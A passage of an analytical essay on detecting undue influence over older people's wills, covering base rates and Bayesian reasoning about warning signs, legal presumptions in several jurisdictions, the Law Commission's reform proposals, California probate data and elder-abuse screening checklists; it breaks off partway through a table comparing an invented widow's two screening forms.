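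**Dating and remarriage.** *Dating Relationships in Older Adulthood* (Brown and Shinohara, 2013) found that about 14% of unmarried Americans aged 57 to 85 were dating when interviewed in 2005 and 2006. Remarriage figures usually count remarriages at any age. The Pew Research Center reported in 2014 that about half of previously married Americans aged 65 and over had remarried, but many of them had done so decades earlier.

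**Religion.** In Pew's *Religious Landscape Study* of 2023–24, 35% of American adults no longer had the religious identity they grew up with. That is also a lifetime figure, and it includes people who left religion altogether as well as converts to a new faith, so the share who convert in any one year must be far smaller.

When Pew compared the same American voters in 2018 and 2020, roughly one in ten had moved from one party to the other. This covers only two years, but many of the moves may have been small, since Pew counted people who merely leaned towards a party.

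AARP, an American organization for older people, and the National Alliance for Caregiving estimated in 2025 that 63 million Americans, about a quarter of adults, had cared for someone in the past year. In McDonald's survey of Canadians aged 55 and over, 13.9% needed and always got help with housework, 4.3% with meals and 1.8% with handling money.

Relatives worry most when a person relies on someone for help with money. Out of 10,000 people in McDonald's survey population, about 180 would be getting such help, while about ten a year would say that someone had forced or misled them over a will or other document. Some of the 180 may be victims without knowing it, but reliance alone would be good evidence of undue influence only if a large share of them were.

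There seem to be no comparable counts of undue influence among converts or people who switch political parties. Any estimate of the proportion of converts who were manipulated is therefore a guess, including the claim that it is negligible.

The widow has a new partner, and the base rate of undue influence among older people with new partners may well be higher than among older people generally. Dating figures put a rough limit on how much higher. If 1,400 out of 10,000 unmarried older people are dating, and undue influence affects 0.4% of the 10,000, there would be 40 cases. Even if a new partner were responsible for all 40, the rate among those dating would be just under 3%. The limit would rise if unmarried people were at greater risk than married ones, which is likely, but the difference would have to be very large for undue influence to be the normal explanation of a late romance.

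### What one marker can tell us

In *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores* (1955), the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen showed that judging a diagnostic sign requires knowing how common the condition is. Their argument also applies to signs of undue influence.

A marker's sensitivity is the share of true cases that show it, and its specificity is the share of innocent cases that do not. Suppose a marker is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and someone looks for it in 10,000 older people at a base rate of 0.4%. Of the 40 true cases, 36 show the marker. Of the 9,960 innocent cases, 10%, or 996, also show it. So 1,032 people come under suspicion, and 36 of them, or 3.5%, are victims. This percentage, the positive predictive value, is easy to confuse with sensitivity. A professional who has heard that a marker is "90% accurate" may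 well believe that nine in ten of the people she flags are victims.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly when we write it in odds:

odds after seeing the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the marker appears in true cases as in innocent ones. Here it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Before the marker is seen, the odds of undue influence are 40 to 9,960, or 1 to 249. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 249, which is again a probability of 3.5%. The marker makes undue influence about nine times as likely as before, but it is still very unlikely.

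The result depends heavily on both the base rate and the specificity:

| Base rate | What the rate represents | Flags that are right, at 90% specificity | Flags that are right, at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Forced or misled over a will or other document, one year, Canada | 0.9% | 8% |
| 0.4% | Attempts to influence a will, since age 65, Canada | 3.5% | 27% |
| 2.6% | Any financial abuse, one year, Canada | 19% | 71% |
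| 6.8% | Any financial abuse, pooled from 28 countries | 40% | 87% |
| 30% | Assumed rate among cases already referred to an agency | 79% | 97% |

Sensitivity is 90% throughout. Even if most victims never report anything and the true rate were 4% rather than 0.4%, the original marker would be correct about 27% of the time, so most of the people it flagged would still be innocent.

The bottom row shows why experienced investigators and worried families can have such different impressions of the same marker. An adult protection worker sees cases that somebody already thought serious enough to refer. If 30% of them are real, about four in five of the cases the marker flags will be real, and she will come to trust it. She would be wrong to recommend it to the general public on that basis, because there only about one in 28 flagged cases would be real.

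If a neighbour referred the widow because her partner answers the telephone, that has already helped to raise the probability of undue influence from 0.4% to 30%. The investigator cannot count it again, so she needs evidence the neighbour did not know about.

The marker in this example is also better than any we know of. Herrmann and colleagues found no research on how common the usual markers are or how much each matters. According to the National Research Council's *Elder Mistreatment* (2003), the standard measures of accuracy work best for conditions that doctors can establish with certainty, such as cancer or high blood pressure. Undue influence can seldom be established with certainty.

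### Some real likelihood ratios

In the 1989 survey, Podnieks and colleagues compared victims of material abuse with everyone else, so we can roughly calculate likelihood ratios for a few circumstances that people often treat as risk factors. Of the victims, 55% were widowed, against 39% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Among victims, 14% had nobody to confide in, against 5% of the rest, a ratio of 2.8. The highest of these ratios was 3.5, for having no one to help in case of illness, which was true of 28% of victims and 8% of the rest.

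Even this last circumstance would be a poor reason to suspect anyone. About 14 of the roughly 50 victims in the sample had no one to help, but so did about 157 people who had reported no material abuse. A social worker who investigated all 171 would find a victim in about one case in twelve. The ratios are also imprecise because the sample included so few victims.

Seeing few people was an even worse warning sign. The 1989 victims had social contact about as often as everyone else. *Risk factors for elder abuse severity* reports that 95.2% of the 2,364 elder abuse victims in a large Canadian study of ageing were in touch with their support network every week or every day. Anyone who looked for victims only among people with little contact would have missed nearly all of them. However, most of this abuse was emotional rather than financial, and someone whose companion turns away callers is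 unlikely to speak to a researcher by telephone, so both studies could easily have missed the most isolated victims.

If the starting odds are 1 to 249, a marker needs a likelihood ratio of 249 to bring them to even. A marker with 90% sensitivity would have to appear in fewer than four innocent cases in a thousand. A much less sensitive marker can be just as strong if it is rare enough in innocent cases. If something happens in only a quarter of true cases but in just one innocent case in a thousand, its ratio is 250. In the invented case of the widow, the false tax bill might be evidence of this kind. Loving partners almost never invent a tax bill. Most manipulators don't either, so its absence proves very little. The FTC's standard warning about romance scams, a request for money from someone the person has never met, probably works the same way, although nobody seems to have measured its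 ratio.

This suggests looking for things that innocent people hardly ever do. The usual lists tend to collect things that victims often experience, which are less useful as warning signs when innocent people often experience them too.

### Why markers cannot simply be added up

One might object that nobody relies on one marker. Herrmann and colleagues report that a task force of the International Psychogeriatric Association suggested that undue influence becomes more likely as the number of red flags grows. If the markers were independent of each other, this would be true and the effect would be large. Three markers with a likelihood ratio of 6 each would have a combined ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, nearly enough to bring the odds to even.

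But markers of undue influence tend to occur together for innocent reasons. A woman with Parkinson's disease whose partner has moved in to look after her has five of the markers listed in the tables of Herrmann and colleagues' article: frailty, taking several medicines, physical dependence on the alleged influencer, receiving care from him and sharing a home with him. All five follow from her being ill and his caring for her, so they shouldn't be counted as five independent pieces of evidence.

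Treating related warning signs as independent can greatly overstate the chance of undue influence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose dependence, isolation and a shared home each occur in 60% of true cases and 10% of innocent ones, a ratio of 6. If the signs were independent, only one innocent person in a thousand would have all three. But suppose illness often brings them together, so that 5% of innocent people and 40% of victims have all three. The combined ratio is then 40 divided by 5, or 8. With a base rate of 0.4%, the chance of undue influence when all three are present is about 3%, but multiplying the separate ratios would put it at about 46%.

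To avoid this mistake, someone would have to count how often the whole combination occurs in innocent cases. Until then, investigators can at best ask whether a new marker would surprise them if the innocent explanation were true. Once they know that the woman is ill and that her partner looks after her, the shared home is unsurprising and should barely change their assessment. It would be surprising if he had also thrown away her sister's letters, because her illness doesn't explain that.

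Some of the published markers are almost unavoidable. The tables list living alone as a characteristic of a vulnerable testator, and living with the testator as a characteristic of an influencer. They also list "a suitor" as a kind of influencer. A widow who lives alone therefore has one marker. If she falls in love and the man moves in, she loses that marker, but he has two, as a suitor and as someone who lives with her.

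### How sure is sure enough

Meehl and Rosen's argument implies that using a marker can produce more errors than ignoring it. In the example of 10,000 people, someone who used the marker would classify 9,000 correctly, while someone who ignored it and declared everybody innocent would classify 9,960 correctly. But the second person would miss all 40 victims, and few people would think that a good policy. Counting correct answers gives equal weight to missing a victim and suspecting an innocent person, although one is usually worse than the other.

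A better rule takes their costs into account. Let *p* be the probability of undue influence in a particular case. Let C(FP) be the harm that a response does in a false positive, and C(FN) the harm that holding back does in a false negative. The expected cost of responding is (1 − *p*) × C(FP), and the expected cost of holding back is *p* × C(FN). Responding is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when

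*p* > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 10% if missing a victim is nine times as bad as troubling an innocent couple.

The threshold for acting on a suspicion of undue influence depends on the response, because some responses do more harm than others when the suspicion is wrong. Suppose a case of undue influence does 100 units of harm if nobody intervenes. Asking a court to put someone else in charge of the widow's affairs might prevent all of it, but might also do 100 units of harm to a happy couple, so the threshold is 50%. A friend could instead ask her in private whose idea the new will was, which would do an innocent couple perhaps one unit of harm through embarrassment. If the question would prevent half the harm in a true case, or 50 units, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A suspicion that is right 3.5% of the time is therefore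 enough to justify asking the question, but not going to court.

But a mild response is only worth making if it does some good. If a frightened or deceived widow would nearly always give a reassuring answer, the question might prevent only ten units of harm. The threshold would then rise to 1 in 11, or about 9%, and 3.5% would no longer be enough to justify asking. In that case, the friend would do better to look for a more useful question than to move straight to a harsher response.

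The harm a question does also depends on how people come to be asked it, because being singled out makes it insulting. A lawyer who sees every client alone as a matter of routine accuses nobody, and the harm to an innocent client may be a tenth of a unit or less. By the same arithmetic, the threshold falls to about 0.2%, which is below the base rate, so it makes sense to see every client alone without waiting for a marker.

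An easy first step can also supply evidence for the next one. The National Research Council describes screening as a multi-stage process in which an investigation follows a positive result, and advises a higher threshold for suspicion when few people are available to investigate. If the widow's answers provided fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, the probability would rise from 3.5% to about 25%. A second piece of equally strong and independent evidence would raise it to about 75%, and only then would it pass the threshold for a court application.

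People will disagree about how harmful each kind of mistake is, and the formula cannot settle that. In his foreword to the 1989 survey, the criminologist Robert Gordon warned of "protective overkill", in which measures designed for children take away the rights of adults. Measuring the harms would help, and a few studies of investigations and blocked payments provide some figures. But the harms also fall on different people. If the widow's children wrongly accuse her partner, she and he bear most of the harm, whereas if they wrongly stay silent, the children may lose an inheritance. The children therefore have a reason to set the threshold too low, even if they love her and are sincere. Her partner has a reason to set it too high, so neither he nor the children should decide alone how much suspicion is enough.

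## Will contests and what court records show

By the time a will contest reaches court, the testator (the person who made the will) is dead, so nobody can ask her in private whose idea it was. The judge has to uphold the will or set it aside, often on weak evidence, so much depends on which side bears the burden of proof. Legislatures and courts have assigned that burden very differently, in effect because they disagree about whether it is worse to miss a victim or to wrong an honest beneficiary.

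### How a presumption works

In most American states, courts presume undue influence once the person contesting a will has proved certain facts, and the beneficiary then has to rebut that presumption. Reid Weisbord, a law professor at Rutgers, explains the steps in the ACTEC Foundation's *The New Undue Influence*, a podcast for estate lawyers.

The contestant must first prove a confidential relationship, meaning one of trust, reliance or dominance that gave the beneficiary power over the testator's decisions. Courts presume this with certain fiduciaries, such as the testator's own lawyer. If the beneficiary is a friend, daughter or lover, the contestant has to show, often from fragmentary evidence, how the two people treated each other over the years. The contestant must then prove suspicious circumstances surrounding the gift, such as haste, secrecy or the beneficiary's part in arranging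 the will. If the contestant proves both, the court infers undue influence, and the person defending the will has to persuade it otherwise.

In the invented case of the widow and the man from the bridge club, her children would first have to show that she relied on him, because he was not her lawyer. Suppose that in the innocent version he had started paying her bills because her eyesight was poor. Bank records would prove that he paid them, and her secrecy and the new will might well count as suspicious circumstances. He would then need evidence that she had acted freely, which a lawyer who had seen her alone could provide. If she had instead copied the will from a form without a lawyer, he could lose the house despite having done nothing wrong.

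In theory, the burden of persuasion matters only when the evidence on both sides is equally strong. That happens more often in will contests than one might expect, because a judge may have too little reliable evidence to form a view. The burden matters even more in courts that require clear and convincing evidence, where the side that bears it can lose even if its evidence is somewhat stronger. In a 1998 Delaware case that Spivack cites, a dissenting judge feared that people who had to prove the absence of undue influence "will rarely be able to satisfy that burden".

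The best argument for the presumption is that the beneficiary is usually the only living person who knows what happened. If he has to explain himself, the court at least hears an account it can check. But a guilty beneficiary knows what happened too, and can prepare a better story than an innocent beneficiary who never expected to need one.

### Carers and other people in positions of influence

Some legislatures have made the contestant's task easier still. The California Law Revision Commission's *Donative Transfer Restrictions* (2008) recounts that the state legislature passed a statute after reports in 1993 that a California lawyer had been drafting estate plans in which elderly clients made large gifts to him and his colleagues. The restrictions later came to cover carers too, under a former rule on care custodians that Horton (2008) describes as a presumption rather than an outright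 ban. California still has special presumptions against both drafting lawyers and carers. In a carer's case, the contestant has to show only that he was the carer of a dependent adult, not that he did anything suspicious.

The rule treats a carer's job as a sign of undue influence. One argument for it is that a person who needs somebody to feed and wash her cannot easily refuse that person much. A professional carer can also avoid the presumption by sending a grateful client to an independent lawyer, who can certify the gift under California law. But a carer who never knew about the will could not have taken that precaution, and would learn of the presumption only after the client's death.

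British Columbia's Wills, Estates and Succession Act, in force since 2014, does not single out any occupation. The person contesting a will has to show that someone was in a position with the potential for dependence or domination of the will-maker. The person defending the will must then prove that there was no undue influence. Because the potential alone shifts the burden of proof, a devoted second husband who did all the driving, shopping and banking for a sick wife might have to prove that he did not unduly influence her will.

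In England and Wales, by contrast, the contestant must prove coercion, which the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* defines as pressure that overpowered the testator's mind without convincing them that they wanted to make that will. English judges presume undue influence over some gifts made during life, so Miss Skinner had to justify the railway stock Miss Allcard gave her. They don't presume it for wills, so the widower who married his carer could leave her the house by will with less risk of a successful challenge than if he gave it to her while he was alive.

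| Rule | What the contestant must show | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Most American states | A confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances | The will's defender must rebut the presumption |
| California, gifts to carers | That the beneficiary was the carer of a dependent adult | The carer must rebut the presumption |
| British Columbia | A position with the potential for dependence or domination | The will's defender must disprove undue influence |
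| England and Wales, current law | Coercion | The will or gift is invalid |
| England and Wales, proposed law | Reasonable grounds to suspect undue influence | The court may infer it, and the will's defender must then disprove it |

### The Law Commission's proposal

The Law Commission, an independent body that advises the British government on law reform, published its proposals in May 2025. It thought the English rule made undue influence too difficult to prove. The evidence is usually circumstantial, and a court tends to conclude from it that the testator was legitimately persuaded. The Commission was also concerned that contestants were claiming the testator had not known and approved what was in the will, when their real complaint was that somebody had pressed her into it.

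Under the proposal, the judge would consider any relationship of influence, the suspected person's conduct in relation to the will, and the circumstances in which the testator made it. If these gave reasonable grounds for suspicion, the judge could infer undue influence. The person defending the will would then have to show, on the balance of probabilities, that it reflected the testator's own freely formed intentions.

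Much would depend on what judges counted as reasonable grounds. Mondaq's *The Law Commission's Recommendations On Bringing The Law On Inheritance*, a lawyers' commentary, expects them to look at whether somebody isolated the testator, controlled her telephone or visitors, or insisted on being present when she discussed legal matters. A contented partner would have little reason to do most of these things. The commentary also expects judges to look closely at radical changes, such as leaving the estate to someone who has only recently entered the testator's life, but this also happens in any late romance where one partner rewrites a will to benefit the other. If judges found reasonable grounds whenever the chance of undue influence reached, say, 20%, four out of five beneficiaries on the borderline would be innocent, and the outcome of their cases would depend on whether anyone had kept good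 records.

Judges could avoid this under the proposal, because if they found reasonable grounds they could infer undue influence but would not have to. A sensible judge might require some conduct that affection doesn't explain before asking a new partner to account for a will.

### Predatory marriage

The Commission also wants to abolish the rule that marriage automatically cancels any earlier will not made with that marriage in mind. Most people have never heard of this rule. It makes marriage profitable for someone after a vulnerable person's money, because a spouse inherits most of the estate when there is no valid will. Mondaq's *Preventing Predatory Marriage* gives the spouse's share as £322,000, all the personal possessions and half of the rest. If a widow with two children remarried and died leaving £600,000 and no new will, her husband would receive £461,000 and her children would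 share £139,000, even if her old will had left them everything.

A person needs less mental capacity to marry than to make a will. *Till Death Us Do Part* (Kertesz, Swinhoe-Standen and Bird, 2026) sets out the two tests. To marry, a person must recognize that two people are committing to join their lives, want others to recognize that status, and understand that marrying and leaving a marriage both require a formal process. The judge who stated this test also regarded capacity to consent to sex as part of it. To make a will, a person must understand what a will does, what they own and who might reasonably expect to benefit, and no delusion may distort their decision. Someone with dementia may pass the marriage test but fail the will test. They can then cancel their will by marrying but cannot write another, although a court can make one for them if somebody asks in time.

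The best-known English case is Joan Blass, who was diagnosed with vascular dementia in 2011 and married a man 24 years younger in October 2015 without her family's knowledge. According to Mondaq's *Predatory Marriage And The Case For Reform*, she died five months later, aged 91, and the marriage had already cancelled her will. Even annulling such a marriage would not revive the will. Relatives who suspect a problem can seldom do much about the inheritance before the person dies, because a will has no effect until then and so cannot yet be challenged.

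Abolishing the rule would help without requiring anybody to decide which marriages are predatory. A manipulator would no longer gain most of an estate simply by marrying his victim, while a happy couple who wanted to change their wills would only have to visit a lawyer. Some genuine widows and widowers would lose out because their spouses never made that change. They could still ask a court for reasonable provision from the estate, and unlike other claimants they would not have to show that they needed it for their maintenance. Given the harm that false positives cause, the measure is attractive because it accuses no innocent people and does them little harm.

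It would not protect everyone, though. Mondaq's *Marriage And The Revocation Of Wills* cites research finding that around 22% of people aged 65 and over have no will to preserve. If the victim still has the capacity to make a will, a manipulator can also get her to write a new one, and the family would still have to prove undue influence.

The government has not decided whether to accept either proposal. In May 2025 the justice minister Sarah Sackman promised that reform would not compromise the protection of elderly and vulnerable people from undue influence (Parallel Parliament, *Wills*, 2025). In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) listed the proposals among those awaiting a decision. The government's agreement with the Commission required a full response by 16 May 2026 (National Law Review, *One Year and Counting*,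 2026). Sackman told the House of Commons on 30 June that the government would respond "in due course" (Westminster Brief, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). Lord Foster, who chairs the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, wrote to her on 29 October that the response was now due.

The government had still not responded in full by 18 November, when the law firm Macfarlanes' *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026) appeared. Lord Foster's letter dealt mainly with electronic wills and the delay. Macfarlanes thinks the government might adopt only some of the reforms, such as electronic wills or the change to the marriage rule, which could leave out the new approach to undue influence.

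### What happened to 175 disputes in California

Arguments about presumptions usually rely on reported appeals, which are a small and unrepresentative sample of disputes. For *The New Undue Influence* (2024), David Horton and Weisbord instead collected 6,817 probate and trust matters from the courts of Alameda and San Francisco counties. California suited the study because its courts must approve most estate settlements, so the terms are often on file.

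Weisbord told the ACTEC Foundation that under the traditional rules, someone who plans to exploit an older person has little to lose. The exploiter inherits if nobody objects and may have to pay for lawyers if somebody does, though some courts have let even the losing side recover its costs from the estate. California has tried to change this with special presumptions, civil claims for undue influence as a form of elder abuse, and double damages and legal fees when the influencer acted in bad faith. In 2013 the estates section of the State Bar opposed double damages, arguing that these disputes were already emotional and hard to prove, and that higher stakes would make them harder to settle.

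Horton and Weisbord found 175 undue influence cases, 2.6% of the files. In 100 of them, the contestant used at least one of the new laws. Of the 175 cases, 121 settled, nine went to a verdict, and 45 did neither.

Horton said on the podcast that eight of the nine verdicts came from trials before a judge alone and that the alleged wrongdoer "won every time". According to the article's review on Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the contestant won one of the nine. Both are right if that victory was in the ninth case, presumably a jury trial. No contestant obtained double damages or any of the other new remedies.

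With so few verdicts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half, so these cases don't show that about eight in nine accusations of undue influence are false. Cases that reach a verdict are also unusual. A beneficiary who has forged letters and moved money into his own account has good reason to settle, while one who did nothing wrong may insist on a trial.

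In settlements, however, contestants who used the new laws did better. For the 57 settlements with known terms, Horton and Weisbord divided what the contestant received by what she would have received if she had won at trial. The average was 51.9% for contestants who used the new laws and 31.5% for those who relied only on the traditional law. The new laws may have strengthened contestants' position in negotiations, as Horton and Weisbord think. But lawyers may also have saved the more serious allegations for the stronger cases, which would have settled for more anyway.

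A large settlement also doesn't show that the beneficiary did something wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the widow's innocent partner inherits a house worth $400,000. Defending the will would cost him $60,000 in fees, and he has a 15% chance of losing because the judge might mistakenly believe her children. Fighting would cost him $120,000 on average, which is the $60,000 in fees plus 15% of $400,000. He would do better to settle for any amount below that, or up to 30% of the house's value, which is close to the average under the traditional law. A guilty partner who expected to conceal most of the evidence might pay the same.

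Four of the disputes involved a marriage that the contestants called a sham. Two couples had married in secret, one person died less than a week after the wedding, and another wedding took place two days before Adult Protective Services found that the person who had set up the trust lacked mental capacity. The last case is the strongest evidence because it bears directly on whether that person could understand what was happening. The others are weaker because older couples often keep a romance from their children, as the Minneapolis daters did, and a couple who have lived together for twenty years may well marry when one of them is dying. A court would learn more from the length of the relationship than from the date of the wedding.

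### Do courts protect the family?

Critics have long suspected that judges and juries use the doctrine of undue influence to enforce their own ideas about who should inherit. Spivack traces the suspicion to Roman law, which let disinherited children challenge an "unduteous" will by pretending that their parent had been insane. Everyone understood that the parent had been sane, but the fiction allowed the court to give the children a share.

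Melanie Leslie argued in *The Myth of Testamentary Freedom* (1996) that American courts do something similar less openly. They praise the freedom to leave property to anyone, but they uphold wills that follow social norms and strike down wills that don't. Ray Madoff went further in *Unmasking Undue Influence* (1997), arguing that the doctrine exists to keep wealth in families and has nothing to do with the testator's freedom.

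*In re Kaufmann's Will*, upheld on appeal in 1964, shows what the critics had in mind. Robert Kaufmann had lived with Walter Weiss in New York for about ten years and left him most of his estate. He had also written a letter telling his family how much happier Weiss had made him. A jury found undue influence, and the appeal judges who upheld the finding thought the gratitude in the letter unreal and exaggerated. They probably would not have written this about a husband's letter praising his wife. Kaufmann had explained an unusual gift in his own words years in advance, as a careful adviser might have recommended, but the judges counted the explanation against him.

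*In re Will of Moses*, which the Supreme Court of Mississippi decided in 1969, is less clear. Fannie Moses left nearly everything to her lover, Clarence Holland, who was fifteen years younger. He was also her lawyer, which would have given any court a reason to examine the gift. But a different lawyer drafted the will, and nobody showed that Holland had taken part. The majority held that the other lawyer had merely written down her wishes without giving her independent advice. The court might have viewed the gift more favorably if Holland had been her husband, but it might also have done so if he had never been her lawyer.

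In *Undue Influence and Gender Stereotypes* (1997), Veena Murthy reviewed 266 appeals decided between 1986 and 1995. The courts found undue influence in 61.8% of the cases about women's wills and 30.3% of those about men's. The difference remained whether or not the testator and the beneficiary were related or romantically involved. Murthy blamed gender bias, noting that judges often described women who made wills as weak and women who benefited from them as scheming.

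The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the women's cases may have differed from the men's in other ways. Older women are more often widowed, for example, and the Canadian survey of 1989 found more widowed people among victims of material abuse. A rough calculation suggests that widowhood cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all the women in Murthy's cases had been widows and none of the men widowers, the Canadian figures would predict a rate of only about 45% for the women, compared with the men's 30%. Illness, dependence and living alone might explain more of the difference, but nobody can tell without knowing how common each was among the women and the men.

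Spivack concluded from such criticism that courts should abandon the doctrine entirely. She accepted that this would sometimes reward people like Roger Jacobs, who had taken money from Rose Lakatosh. But she thought the doctrine had done nothing to help Lakatosh while she was alive and being robbed, and that it was not obviously fair for relatives who had abandoned her to gain at the expense of someone who had kept her company for a time. If legislatures want children to inherit, Spivack argued, they should guarantee them a share by law. Her point that the doctrine comes too late to help the victim is strong, but abolishing it would also leave contestants without a remedy when they could prove that somebody had manipulated a competent person without lies or threats.

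### Why Horton and Weisbord found something different

Horton and Weisbord found no meaningful link between the outcome of a case and the parties' relationship to the person who died. Contestants from the family did no better than contestants from outside it. According to Jotwell, accused spouses may have done worse than accused strangers.

Murthy's main finding was about whether the testator was a man or a woman, and Horton and Weisbord's was about who belonged to the family, so both could be true. But Horton and Weisbord do conflict with Leslie and Madoff, and there are several possible reasons.

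Kaufmann's partner, Weiss, could not have married him, and the judges regarded the relationship itself as abnormal. Same-sex couples can now marry throughout the United States, so a man in Weiss's position might count as family. The California result does not show that the bias has disappeared from the rest of the country, because Alameda and San Francisco are among the most socially liberal counties. A jury there may be comfortable with a bequest to a younger lover that would offend a jury elsewhere.

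Leslie and Madoff relied on published opinions, and Murthy counted appeals. Few disputes reach either stage, and those that do often raise a difficult legal question or involve a great deal of money. A scholar looking for prejudice in these opinions will find some shocking examples but cannot tell how common they are. Trial files are better for estimating this because they include routine cases.

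George Priest and Benjamin Klein pointed out in 1984 that people tend to settle disputes when both sides can predict the outcome. If every lawyer knows that a judge dislikes bequests to lovers, a lover will give up much of the inheritance in a settlement to avoid going before that judge. The verdicts would then show almost no sign of the bias, but relatives should receive more in settlements than other contestants do. Horton and Weisbord examined settlements and did not find this pattern, which is better evidence against the family theory than nine verdicts could be.

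Still, their result is weaker than the review's statement that they had statistically disproved the theory. They knew the terms of only 57 settlements, which was enough to detect the gap of 20 percentage points between users of the new and the traditional laws, but they could easily have missed an advantage of five or ten points for relatives. Together, the studies suggest that prejudice decided some cases in the past and probably distorted a fair number of appeals. They don't support the belief that an unmarried partner in California today will lose to the children because he is not family.

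The doctrine of undue influence doesn't always favour relatives. *Jury Finds Undue Influence, Mistake In Will Of 86-Year-Old* describes a dispute in Hawaii over the will of a Ms Herbert, who left most of her estate to a 26-year-old friend. She cancelled a power of attorney held by older friends, gave a new one to him, and then signed the will in December 1989. She died six months later, and the First Church of Christ Scientist challenged the will. After a month-long trial, the jury took three days to decide that it was invalid. A wish to keep money in the family cannot explain that verdict, although the jurors may have disapproved of a friendship with a sixty-year age gap.

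### From court files to warning signs

A court's finding of undue influence can be overturned on appeal, so it is not a sure source of confirmed cases for testing markers. In one New York case, the plaintiff had been a beneficiary of two brokerage accounts until the owner removed him and named the defendant instead. A jury found undue influence. According to New York Appellate Digest's *The Jury Rendered a Verdict in Favor of Plaintiff* (2026), the appeal court held that the proof was speculative and that the judge should have dismissed the claim. A researcher who relied on the jury's verdict would have counted the owner as a victim. The reversal doesn't establish that the defendant was innocent either, because the appeal judges decided only that the plaintiff had not proved his case.

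There are also far too few verdicts to work with. Out of 6,817 files in California, the contestant won a verdict in one. If the Canadian survey's rate of 0.4% is used as a stand-in, about 27 of the people behind those files would have been victims. The 175 disputes might include all of them or hardly any. A contest requires somebody who would gain from overturning the will, suspects something and can afford a lawyer. An older person with no close relatives and a small estate may have nobody like that, however badly she was treated. A disappointed son with money, on the other hand, can sue a stepmother who did nothing wrong.

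But probate files could supply a record of innocent cases, which nearly all research on markers lacks. Horton and Weisbord's collection contained more than 6,600 matters without an undue influence case. Some must involve undue influence that nobody noticed, but most probably don't. Researchers could count how many of these testators married in their last year, changed their wills shortly before death or left a large share to someone absent from an earlier will. The four suspicious weddings, for example, would be easier to interpret if someone had counted the late weddings that no one challenged.

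## Checklists and screening scales

The checklists that social workers, doctors and lawyers use come almost entirely from the study of victims. Some are mnemonics of four or five letters, and others are forms with dozens of boxes.

### The models

In *The Encyclopedia of Elder Care* (2018), Bennett Blum and Esperanza Gómez-Durán describe the five models that evaluators use most. A task force of the International Psychogeriatric Association, a society for specialists in the mental health of older people, published the association's own list of red flags in *The wills of older people* (2008).

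| Model | Origin | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| SODR | American case law | Susceptibility of the victim, opportunity to influence, disposition to do so, a result that looks like the effect |
| SCAM | A behavioural version of SODR | Susceptibility, a confidential relationship, active procurement of the transaction, monetary loss |
| IDEAL | Financial abuse cases in the 1990s | Isolation, dependency, emotional manipulation or exploitation of a weakness, acquiescence, loss |
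| Domestic violence model | Abusive relationships, stalking and sexual assault | Keeping the victim unaware and isolated, creating fear, dependency and shame, occasional kindness |
| CULT | Margaret Singer's work on cults | Keeping the person unaware, controlling time and surroundings, creating dependency, replacing old attitudes with new ones, allowing no criticism |
| IPA red flags | Consensus of a task force | Social factors such as bereavement, psychological and physical factors such as dementia, legal factors such as an unexpected will |

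NAPSA's *Definition of Undue Influence* (2016), a set of training slides for American adult protection workers, lists four features that the models share: the victim's characteristics, the influencer's power, improper tactics, and an unfair or "unnatural" outcome. These became the four factors in California's statute. Quinn, Goldman and colleagues had found similar features in writing on prisoners of war, hostages, cults, battered women and confidence tricksters. They also cite a will case that Sir Francis Bacon heard in 1617, in which a woman pretended to be fond of a weak old man, turned him against his relatives, and used threats to stop him revoking a will in her favour.

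This agreement is impressive, but it is less useful than it seems for judging a late romance. Isolation and dependency are good evidence of coercion in a prison camp or hostage situation because they have no innocent explanation there, but in families they often have one.

The models also differ in how much the influencer must have done. The domestic violence and cult models consist almost entirely of the influencer's actions. Under IDEAL, isolation can result from illness, a house move or a history of bad relationships, so nobody need have caused it on purpose. Acquiescence (the victim's apparent consent) is also one of IDEAL's five factors, so a widow who says she wanted the new will may seem to confirm the suspicion. Blum and Gómez-Durán define acquiescence as consent that rests on things like dependency and misleading information. But an evaluator would have to establish those things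 separately, and the consent would then add no further evidence of undue influence.

Blum and Gómez-Durán recommend using several models together to improve accuracy. But a woman's dependence on her partner counts towards susceptibility in SODR and SCAM and towards dependency in IDEAL and CULT, so four models can agree because of a single fact.

### The California Undue Influence Screening Tool

In 2010 Quinn, Goldman and colleagues hoped for something like a diagnostic rule, perhaps with six to ten criteria of which four to six had to be present. The California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST), which followed the 2014 statute, has no such rule. Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed it by reviewing earlier models and tools and holding focus groups with 33 people from California's Adult Protective Services (APS), the agencies that investigate reports of elder abuse. Fifteen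 APS staff then tried out a draft, and the researchers interviewed four experts on elder abuse and two administrators. This is a sensible way to learn what experienced workers look for and whether they can use a form, but it cannot show that they are looking for the right things.

The form itself, *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016), has four groups of boxes, one for each factor in the statute. Many of the boxes are more specific than the statute's wording:

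- **Client's vulnerability:** problems with hearing, vision or speech, language barriers, and a chaotic home.
- **Influencer's authority or power:** being the client's landlord or immigration sponsor, controlling the client's finances, or having access to the home and private papers.
- **Actions or tactics:** promising to make the client rich, making false claims, moving in, and replacing the client's usual lawyer or doctor.
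- **Unfair or improper outcomes:** loss of a home, physical or mental decline, and violation of rights such as the right to marry.

The worker can add examples beside each group and finishes by filling in a summary box for each of the four groups, but there is no score. The suggested next steps range from interviewing friends and neighbours to contacting the police or referring the client for a conservatorship, depending on the supervisor and the agency's policy. Every group has a box for finding nothing, but none has a box for evidence against undue influence, such as a private conversation in which the client explained the gift well, so a worker would have to record such evidence in the comments.

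### The widow's two forms

Suppose an APS worker fills in CUIST for the widow from the bridge club and knows all the facts.

| CUIST box | Manipulated widow | Happy widow |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional distress, such as grief | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated from others | Yes | Arguably |
| Influencer has an intimate relationship with her | Yes | Yes |
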